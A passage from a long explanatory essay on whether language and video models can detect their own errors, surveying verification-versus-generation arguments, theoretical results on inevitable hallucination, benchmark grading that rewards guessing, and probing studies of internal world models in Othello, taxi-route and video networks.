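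A camera would not be enough by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Such a model would capture much more of the world's structure than a language model does. But it would still be predicting recordings, with no standard for how well they match the world. On their account, a video generator also lacks such a standard unless some of its training rewards clips for being right.

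Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are correct, this doesn't give a model the ability to detect its errors. They explicitly do not claim that models have any conception of truth or falsity, and they note that a system can have the job of representing something and do it badly, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. RLHF also rewards what the human raters believe, so a falsehood they share would earn a high score. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

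### When checking is easier than producing

A model that generates unreliable answers can still be a useful checker if checking an answer is easier than generating one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Likewise, solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid by making sure each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

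If a model has this advantage, it can produce many answers and keep only those that pass its own check. For the careless generator in the earlier table, this screening raised the share of sound outputs from 20% to 69%. The check can be imperfect, but it must catch errors that the model makes.

Developers can also train a model directly to check solutions, by showing it a solution, asking whether it is correct and rewarding the right verdict. This is easy for factorisation, because a program can produce millions of correct and incorrect examples, already labelled. The training gives the model information about errors that ordinary text may lack, since most published solutions are correct and few include a record of failed attempts.

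A video of someone pouring water from a jug into a glass is harder to check. If both containers have straight sides and the jug is twice as wide as the glass, its cross-section has four times the area, so the level in the glass should rise 4 centimetres for every 1 centimetre the level falls in the jug, measured upright. But a jug tilts as it pours, real glasses taper, and the camera may view both at an angle. To apply the rule, the checker has to work out the three-dimensional shapes from the picture and allow for the water still in the air. That requires much of the knowledge a generator needs to produce the clip properly.

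Passing the volume check also wouldn't prove that the clip is right, because the stream could still bend the wrong way or the splashes could hang in the air too long. There is no list of tests for water comparable to the 27 that prove a sudoku grid is correct.

Checking keeps some of its advantage over generating when the output is video, because a checker needs only one violation to reject a clip, whereas the generator has to get everything right. Noticing that a tool has passed through the side of an aquarium is much easier than drawing the whole scene convincingly. Checking is probably easier when a simple rule is visibly broken, and not much easier otherwise. Labels are also harder to get for video, because a program can mark factorisations automatically, but someone has to watch or measure the water to judge whether its motion is right.

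### Proposing and verifying

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, doubt that language models benefit when a check is easy to compute. In their view, a language model answers by retrieving something roughly similar from its training data. If so, its performance depends on whether that data contained anything similar, not on how hard the task is to compute, and there is no reason to expect good criticism from a model that has seen correct solutions but few corrections.

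Their evidence comes from planning and puzzles. In Blocksworld, which involves planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, it solved one. Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 356 to zero. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning software, so the models were apparently relying on familiar wording.

The researchers tested GPT-4's checking on graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Verifying a colouring only requires checking each link once, but GPT-4 was no better at this than at finding a colouring. When the researchers had it criticise and revise its own answers, the results got worse because it rejected some of its correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

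All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and one of the arguments is also weaker now. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a language model spends a fixed amount of time on each token, however hard the question is, and say this rules out principled reasoning. But a model that writes a longer chain of reasoning for a harder problem does spend more time on it. They reply that this changes the prompt or the training, which is true but does not show that the resulting checks are bad. Their complaint about criticism applies to models that have not trained on corrections, so they also leave room for training that rewards checking.

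Their remedy is a loop in which the language model proposes a plan and outside programs, called critics, test it. If any critic finds a fault, the model gets the criticism and tries again. The loop outputs a plan only when every critic accepts it. The model can also help write the critics' rules, provided that people check those rules first.

The guarantee depends on the critics being sound, meaning that they catch every faulty answer (100% recall), however many the generator produces. The loop may still never finish, because the generator may never propose a correct answer.

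An outside check doesn't require physical contact. In the 24 puzzle, an example from Kambhampati and colleagues, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Any calculator can confirm this, but the language model's own criticisms of such answers were "often quite off the mark". Other tasks are harder to check. Essays have no formal test of quality, and although a simulator can stand in for a verifier, Kambhampati and colleagues point out that someone has to write the simulator. A clip of pouring water is harder to check than the puzzle but easier than an essay. The physics is exact, but a program can apply it only after something has converted the pixels into volumes and speeds, and a mistake in that conversion could let a faulty clip through.

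### Generators that review their own drafts

Luma AI says its video generator, Ray3, "judges early drafts, and retries until your quality bar is met". The company's chief executive, Amit Jain, compared earlier generators to slot machines and said Ray3 can "evaluate its own outputs, and refine results". He credited this ability with significantly improving accuracy and quality. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Ray3 can judge whether its output makes sense before presenting it.

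These statements omit how many faulty drafts Ray3 catches and how many sound ones it rejects. Better final clips would not show that it detects physical errors, since a system could also improve its output by making ten drafts and keeping the sharpest. Luma also describes the standard as the user's "quality bar", and SiliconANGLE says the review helps preserve the user's artistic vision. A clip could meet both standards and still contain the same error as the ramp video.

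A proper test would have Ray3 judge a set of its own drafts that people had already sorted into physically sound and faulty. It would also have to establish which part of Ray3 does the judging. A pure video generator can't deliver a verdict, so Ray3 must include something else, and Luma doesn't specify in its description how closely that part is related to the generator.

### Where the views make different predictions

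The critics, the supporters of scale and training, and Kambhampati's side mostly argue about different tasks, so few have made directly comparable predictions. Still, their positions imply different answers about physical errors.

| Change to the system | If physical grounding is essential | If scale and training are enough | If an outside check is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train a larger generator on more of the same kind of data | It remains poor at spotting its own physical errors | It gets steadily better at spotting them | It makes fewer errors, but its verdicts still cannot be trusted alone |
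| Developers reward the model for correct verdicts | It gains little on physical errors | It improves, even on new kinds of error | It improves mainly on errors like those in training |
| A program with no physical contact checks the output | The program helps with maths and code, but much less with physical events | The program adds less and less as models improve | The program helps wherever it is sound |
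| The model learns by acting on real objects, but still judges its own output | It improves a great deal | It improves about as much as it would with other good data | It improves little, unless a measurement decides the verdict |

Tests on maths and code barely distinguish the first view from the third, because both predict that a proof checker or a test program will help. Tests on physical errors distinguish them better. If a program that has never interacted with the physical world can reliably detect impossible motion in a generated clip, then the check does not require physical grounding, although people may have needed experiments to discover the rules it applies.

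Testing the second view requires unfamiliar errors. If a model learned to flag tools that pass through glass after seeing a thousand labelled examples, that would show that training works for that error. To show that it had learned a general check, the same model would also have to notice the error in the sliding blocks, where two objects each move normally but arrive at the wrong times, without having seen any examples of that kind.

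## What theory proves about detecting one's own errors

Some critics say that language models will never reliably catch their own errors, however large they become. Tests on today's models cannot establish this, because a better model might pass them, so the claim needs a proof. Researchers have proved three relevant results, but each relies on assumptions that differ a good deal from the conditions in which people use chatbots and video generators.

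### Learning from correct examples alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could learn from examples to tell if a model ever produces errors. They adapted E. Mark Gold's 1960s setting for studying how a learner could identify a language from samples of it. A "language" here is any set of strings, which Karbasi and colleagues interpret as the statements that are true in one possible world.

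The detector has a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and can look up whether a statement is true in any of them. It does not know which world is the actual one, K. At each step t it receives one more statement that is true in K, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also look up whether a statement belongs to G, the set of everything the model can output. It then gives a verdict d_t, which is 1 if it judges the model free of errors and 0 otherwise. The detector succeeds if its verdict is right from some step t* onwards:

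d_t = 1 if G ⊆ K, and d_t = 0 if not, for every t > t*

Nothing tells the detector when it has reached t*.

The sliding blocks give a small example with two nested languages. In one world, two blocks on identical ramps always arrive together. In the other, they may arrive together or apart:

L₁ = {together}, L₂ = {together, apart}

Suppose a video generator produces some clips of blocks arriving together and others of blocks arriving apart. The clips of blocks arriving apart are errors if L₁ is the actual world, but not if L₂ is. In L₁, every correct example the detector sees shows blocks arriving together. These examples are also consistent with L₂, so they never rule it out. The detector can still succeed by assuming L₁ until it sees a correct example of blocks arriving apart, which must eventually appear if L₂ is the actual world.

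This strategy of starting with the smaller world fails for some infinite lists. Suppose that in world n a dropped ball can bounce at most n times, and that in one further world it can bounce any number of times:

L_n = {1, 2, …, n} for every n, and L_∞ = {1, 2, 3, …}

The generator makes clips with every number of bounces, so it is free of errors only in L_∞. An opponent can defeat the detector by first showing it one-bounce clips until it reports that the generator makes errors. A working detector must eventually report this, because it would receive the same clips in world 1. The opponent then shows it two-bounce clips until it reports errors again, then three-bounce clips, and so on. Every number of bounces appears in the full sequence, so the actual world is L_∞ and the generator makes no errors, but the detector never stops reporting them. A detector that avoided this mistake would fail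 in one of the other worlds.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is exactly as hard as identifying the actual world:

a list of worlds allows detection in the limit ⇔ it allows identification in the limit

If a learner can identify the actual world, a detector can compare the model's outputs with that world, checking one more statement at each step, so it eventually reaches any error. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector by treating each possible world as though it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any world that lacks a true statement. Any other wrong world contains all the truths plus some falsehoods, so the detector eventually flags it. The learner picks the first world on the list that passes both tests.

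Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Every world L on the list must have a finite set of its own statements that does not fit inside any smaller world contained in L. L_∞ has no such set, because any finite set of bounce counts has a largest number m and therefore fits inside L_m. Karbasi and colleagues say that very few lists meet Angluin's condition. One of their examples is wrong. They say detection is impossible when each language consists of the multiples of some number i, but the smallest number shown so far eventually equals i, which identifies the language. This error does not affect the theorem.

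Detection becomes possible for every list if the examples also include false statements and every statement eventually appears with its correct label. The detector passes the model until one of the model's outputs appears labelled "false". In world 3, for example, it rejects the model once "four bounces" appears with that label.

This detector never has to judge an unlabelled statement. A real detector would have to recognise new errors after learning from a limited number of labelled ones, and the theorem doesn't show that it could. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are enough and what happens if some labels are wrong.

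The verdict also covers everything the model could ever output, so a single falsehood among billions of true statements counts as a failure. Someone checking one clip needs a verdict on that clip, and may be happy with a detector that is right 99% of the time. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker test that would only determine whether the share of errors exceeds some threshold.

Finally, the impossibility depends on nested worlds. If every question has exactly one answer in every world, one world's truths cannot be a strict subset of another's, and correct examples alone are enough to learn to detect errors in the limit. For example, a person's real birthday rules out every other date. Video is harder because a prompt usually allows many clips, and a recording of one does not rule out the rest. Text also contains fact-checks, corrections and marked homework, which serve as labelled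 errors, while recorded video has few equivalents. The negative result therefore fits video generators better than language models, though it doesn't fit either closely.

### Why a well-calibrated generator makes mistakes

In Gold's setting, producing true statements is easier than detecting errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any list of infinite languages, a generator can eventually produce nothing but new, true statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude the opposite, that generating is harder than classifying. The results are compatible because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can be confined to a narrow range of safe statements, whereas Kalai and colleagues consider one meant to match the whole range of its training text.

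They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. They then use the same probabilities to classify statements. Half the test items come from the training distribution p, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then:

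err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them. If the model gave these statements too much or too little probability, rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, so the first stage of training tends to make δ small.

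Suppose there are 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and the training text includes the birthdays of 800. There are 364,000 false birthday statements and 2,000 valid ones, counting "I don't know" as a valid answer for each person. One model gives the correct birthdays for those 800 and spreads its guesses for each of the other 200 evenly over 365 dates. Another also gives the correct birthdays for the 800 but answers "I don't know" for the rest, although that answer never appears in the training text.

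| | Model that guesses | Model that admits doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 · err_iiv | 20% | 20% |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| δ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on error rate | 19.5% | None |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0 |

The model that admits doubt escapes the bound by departing from its training distribution, which shows up as a large δ.

In the proof, a false statement above the cutoff adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate but at least 1/|E| to the generator's, which gives the factor of 2. The classifier wrongly rejects valid statements below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives the region below the cutoff about as much probability as the training distribution does. Valid statements there can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must go to errors.

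Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model will lack using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) has an earlier version of this bound that doesn't account for prompts or abstentions.

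The 20% is approximate. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 99%, subtracts 2/364 (for birthdays), δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Even with δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

None of this shows that the model cannot detect its errors, because an error can be inevitable and still easy to detect. In the birthday example, the model that guesses gives each date it knows a probability of 1/1,000 and each guess 1/365,000. Discarding every output below the cutoff would remove all its errors and fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers. Real models' probabilities separate correct answers from errors less cleanly, and a falsehood that the training text often repeats would get a high probability and pass the cutoff.

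Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. They point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if the system said "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) shows more broadly that, for any list of models a computer could write out, one can construct a set of true answers on which every model goes wrong. For each model in the list, the construction chooses a question and makes its true answer differ from the model's output, so even "I don't know" counts as an error. A later version of the theorem extends this to infinitely many questions. But infinitely many questions can still be a tiny share of those people ask, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*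 (2025) responds by considering how probable the errors are.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to admit doubt, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than admitting doubt. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

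If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability q scores q − L(1 − q) on average by answering. This is better than abstaining only if q > L/(1 + L), so q must be above 75% when the penalty is 3 points and above 90% when it is 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of grading using four models and 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the abstaining version lower. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the abstaining version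 scored higher for all four models.

However, changing the grading did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the extra check, all four models still guessed too often when told the penalty was 3 or 9, and they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### A fixed amount of computing per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument in *Hallucination Stations* on computing time. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a standard language model performs about N²·d operations to produce the next token, however hard the question is. They found that the small model Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation.

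Their theorem concerns a prompt that contains a task of size n, with n < N, which takes on the order of n³ steps or more. They conclude that the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Its proof defines a problem whose answer is the opposite of what a fast program gives when run on its own code. A slower program can solve this problem by running the fast one and reversing its answer. No fast program can, because when run on its own code it would have to give the opposite of the answer it gives.

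Sikka and Sikka apply the same reasoning to checking answers. A model would have to consider about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative. They conclude that one language model cannot in general verify another's work on such tasks.

The argument proves less than this, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that some hard problems exist, not that any particular practical task is one of them. The theorem also describes how computing time grows with input size, so it implies little about tasks of ordinary size. For example, Llama performed enough operations on 17 tokens to carry out n³ steps for any n up to 4,780, if it could use them all. A model that detects that a task is too big can also report this, which takes far less computation than solving the task.

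This limit, like the one in Kambhampati and colleagues' argument, applies to each token and not to the whole answer. A model that writes n tokens of reasoning performs at least n times as many operations as it does for the first token, which is enough in principle for tasks that take n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, but call this an intuition they have yet to analyse rigorously. Their reasons are that each step is still limited and that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The first reason overlooks that small steps add up, as they do in long division. The second is right for tasks whose number of steps grows exponentially. Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle they cite, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, which is too many for any solver to list in a short answer.

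They also accept that several language models working together can do more than one model can alone. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about reasoning models, because a second model that continues the first one's text does much the same computation as a single model that keeps writing.

A model can also use a program to do the computation, and a developer can run that program on every output, whether or not the model calls it.

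Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking has a further problem, because some answers, like the prime factors of 8,051, take much less computation to check than to produce. One of their own examples, multiplying two matrices (square grids of numbers), shows this. If matrices A and B each have 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a program can pick a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three million multiplications, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Twenty such tests take 60 million multiplications, and a wrong product passes all of them less than once in a million.

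In the route example, the difficulty of checking the answer depends on what the model claims. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is under 1,000 kilometres takes 20 additions. It is hard to confirm that the route is the shortest, although known methods need hundreds of millions of steps rather than 10¹⁶.

### Which impossibility claims survive

Each result supports a claim that something is impossible under certain conditions. Correct examples alone cannot guarantee error detection when the possible worlds are nested as they were in the bouncing balls example. A calibrated model that never expresses uncertainty will get some unfamiliar facts wrong. No fixed amount of computing is enough for every possible check. But none of these results limits the share of its errors that a model could catch in practice, so they do not show that models can never check themselves reliably.

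None of the three assumes physical grounding either. Karbasi and colleagues' result depends on labelled errors, and the label for the ramp clip could come from a person, a program that applies the equation for sliding blocks, or a pair of sensors. A camera alone would add only correct examples, because it records only events that happened. A robot also sees only possible events, but it can make predictions. If it predicts that the heavier block will arrive first and then measures both arriving together, it has a labelled error. A simulator could supply the same label without physical contact if its physics is right.

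## Whether text and video models form internal models of the world

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that a model does not form a world model by training on text or recorded video. None of the proofs settles this, but researchers have tested it in two ways. Some look inside a network for a record of the world, and others infer from the network's answers what kind of world they imply. These methods can give opposite results for the same network, largely because they measure different things.

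Assessing error detection requires separating three properties of a network's information about the world. The information is *present* if a simple function can read it from the network's internal activity, which is roughly the minimum that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set. It is *coherent* if the network's outputs all fit one possible world, so that two descriptions of the same situation lead to the same predictions. It is *used in review* if the network's assessment of a finished output depends on it. For the ramp clip, a network might encode the speed of each block (present) and predict the same arrival time whichever side the camera films from (coherent), but still approve the clip (not used in review).

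### How probing works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs a finished network on many examples, records the vector x that it computes at some layer, and trains the probe on those vectors alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = softmax(W · x)

Each row of W holds the weights for one possible answer, and softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. If the probe does well on new examples, x carries information about the fact.

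A probe can accurately predict a fact that the network has not worked out or does not use. A probe with layers of its own may work the fact out from raw input that passes through the network, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network. A network may also carry information that does not affect its output. To test for this, researchers change the information inside the network and check whether the output changes to match.

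### A board recovered from lists of moves

The best-known probing experiments use Othello, a game on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. It was given no board or rules, and each of the 60 possible moves was just a token. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with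 it from the training data.

A probe with one extra layer recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility, left open by these results, that the more powerful probe was itself computing the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The network had apparently recorded discs as "mine" and "yours". A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's, so its colour can't be computed as a weighted sum of ownership and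 turn.

Even a score of 99.6% needs a baseline, because many discs keep their original colour and are easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the real board can be predicted from an imaginary board on which no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe on the network closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network carries information about the flips.

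Editing this internal board also changes the moves the network predicts. Li and colleagues altered the activity so that the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a multiple of one vector, the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", to the activity at each layer.

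So the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. This refutes premise 4 as a general claim about text. The internal board also seems to fit Marcus's stricter definition, at least within a game, because it changes as the game does. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves determine the board exactly, whereas a written description of two sliding blocks usually leaves out most of what affects their motion.

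Even in Othello, the network does not rely only on its internal board to predict legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates this board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board became correct. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves at that stage, so the network seems to use both methods.

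Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. When trained on the most data, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%. Previous training on ordinary language mostly made the models worse at the game.

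Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' internal states closely matched one another, and they present this as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller. The match is good evidence that different models learn the same structure from the moves. But Harnad asked how symbols connect to what we sense, and agreement between models that have seen only moves does not provide that connection.

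### The taxi routes

A probe can find the right information in a network whose answers contradict each other, so testing for coherence requires a different method. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for contradictions in directions for taxi rides.

The training data came from the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

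All three networks looked excellent by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

However, a high share of legal turns is weak evidence that a model has formed an internal model of the world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions, because the columns are rarely full.

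Their own test uses pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions can legally follow both. The network trained on shortest routes met this requirement for only about 10% of pairs, and the one trained on random walks for about 50%. A second test checks whether a network distinguishes different intersections. The random-walk network passed it almost perfectly, but the shortest-route network identified only 20% of the continuations that were legal from one intersection and illegal from the other.

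Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional slips do not explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

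They also imposed detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table shows the share of journeys for which each network still gave a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
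| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk network had impossible streets too, but it handled most detours well, so impossible streets do not necessarily cause failed detours. A network can be incoherent by these measures and still work reliably on a related task. The other two networks may have failed on detours for a different reason. A network trained only on shortest routes has been given no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so it could fail at that even if its internal map were accurate.

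*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to distinguish poor planning from a poor internal map by testing only journeys that require planning no further ahead than the training routes did. It also reports that adding layers improved performance substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect a shallow network, but depth does not explain all of them, because the random-walk network in Vafa and colleagues' study already had 48 layers.

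Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The two had seemed similar when judged by probes and legal-move rates. But the random-game network was coherent and played nearly perfect games after forced changes of move, whereas the championship network usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately after forced changes. In both Othello and the taxi study, training data with varied and even pointless behaviour produced the more coherent model. That is discouraging for video models, since people mostly film what usually happens.

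### Orbits without gravity

A network could also have a coherent model for one task and fail to apply it to another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by examining a network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. Given a few examples of the force on a planet, a person who understands gravity will predict others using Newton's law, and a network that has learned the law should do something similar.

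The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions over time. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network only had to learn that the force points at the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

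In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to describe the network's predictions of the size of the force. Newton's law gives:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same program to a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

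An orbit barely reveals a planet's mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star. The force therefore can't be calculated from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test orbit in the training data, which left distance as the only variable within an orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the recovered law was still wrong.

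A simpler experiment shows how the failure depends on the size of the world. An agent moves left or right, or stays put, along a line of two to five positions, and a network learns from lists of its moves. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists that ended at the same position. They repeated this for 100 labellings. Networks did well with two positions and worse with more. With five, the transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, even though its next moves were always legal.

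In Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Training had evidently preserved the information needed for the next move and kept the rest less accurately. Checking for errors may require the rest, since a claim about who is winning, for example, depends on every disc.

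This is hard to reconcile with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe, unless a network can represent the board almost completely without relying on that representation when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe cannot show which of several readable representations a network uses. Their own test, though, may miss information that the network holds, because brief extra training may not draw on it.

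Their results on new tasks are also more positive than their conclusion suggests. When they trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board, one already trained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The first model had clearly learned something about the board from predicting moves that it could reuse.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, and had to fill in the missing force sizes. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, so this looks like a failure to apply knowledge. However, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, and the test covered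 only five solar systems. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Physics inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used probes to find where physical information appears in two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. An encoder turns a video into internal vectors but does not generate video. The researchers chose encoders partly because diffusion models spread their computation over many denoising steps, which makes them harder to analyse.

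One test used pairs of videos that match except for a single impossible event, such as an object vanishing or a cube becoming a cone. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, a probe distinguished the possible videos from the impossible ones with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. About a third of the way through the network, its accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so a detector that reads only the last layer would miss some of the available information.

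VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels, the kind of training that LeCun considers a dead end. Its largest version showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one. This is evidence against limiting premise 4 to models that learn to reproduce every detail, but it may also mean that such models need to be larger. The study's results don't show which is right, because the models also differed in their training data.

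Joseph and colleagues then made simple videos of a moving ball and probed the encoders for its motion. They could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the early layers, but they could read its direction only at about the depth where they could also tell possible events from impossible ones. A physics engine would calculate the direction once and reuse it to judge whether an event was possible. The encoders apparently do not reuse it this way, because the vectors that carry direction overlap with those that carry possibility no more than random vectors would.

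The two do depend on some of the same mechanisms. Blocking connections between nearby moments in those layers reduced the probe's accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 52%, but reduced accuracy at recognising objects in still images only from 34% to 30%.

In the ramp clip, a network could therefore encode both blocks' speeds without using them in any signal that something is wrong. The impossible events in the study were also much cruder than a wrong arrival time, and Joseph and colleagues did not test forces or contact between objects.

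Their study shows that physical information is present in the encoder, but it leaves largely untested whether that information is coherent or used to review output. The probe learned to distinguish possible from impossible events from labelled examples, so the classification came from the probe rather than the encoder. They could also shift the network's representation of the ball's direction by changing dozens of features together, but this changed only a probe's readout, because an encoder doesn't produce moves or frames. Two separate questions are whether probes can find similar signals in video generators and whether V-JEPA's own prediction errors reveal impossible events without labels.

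### From choosing a move to checking one

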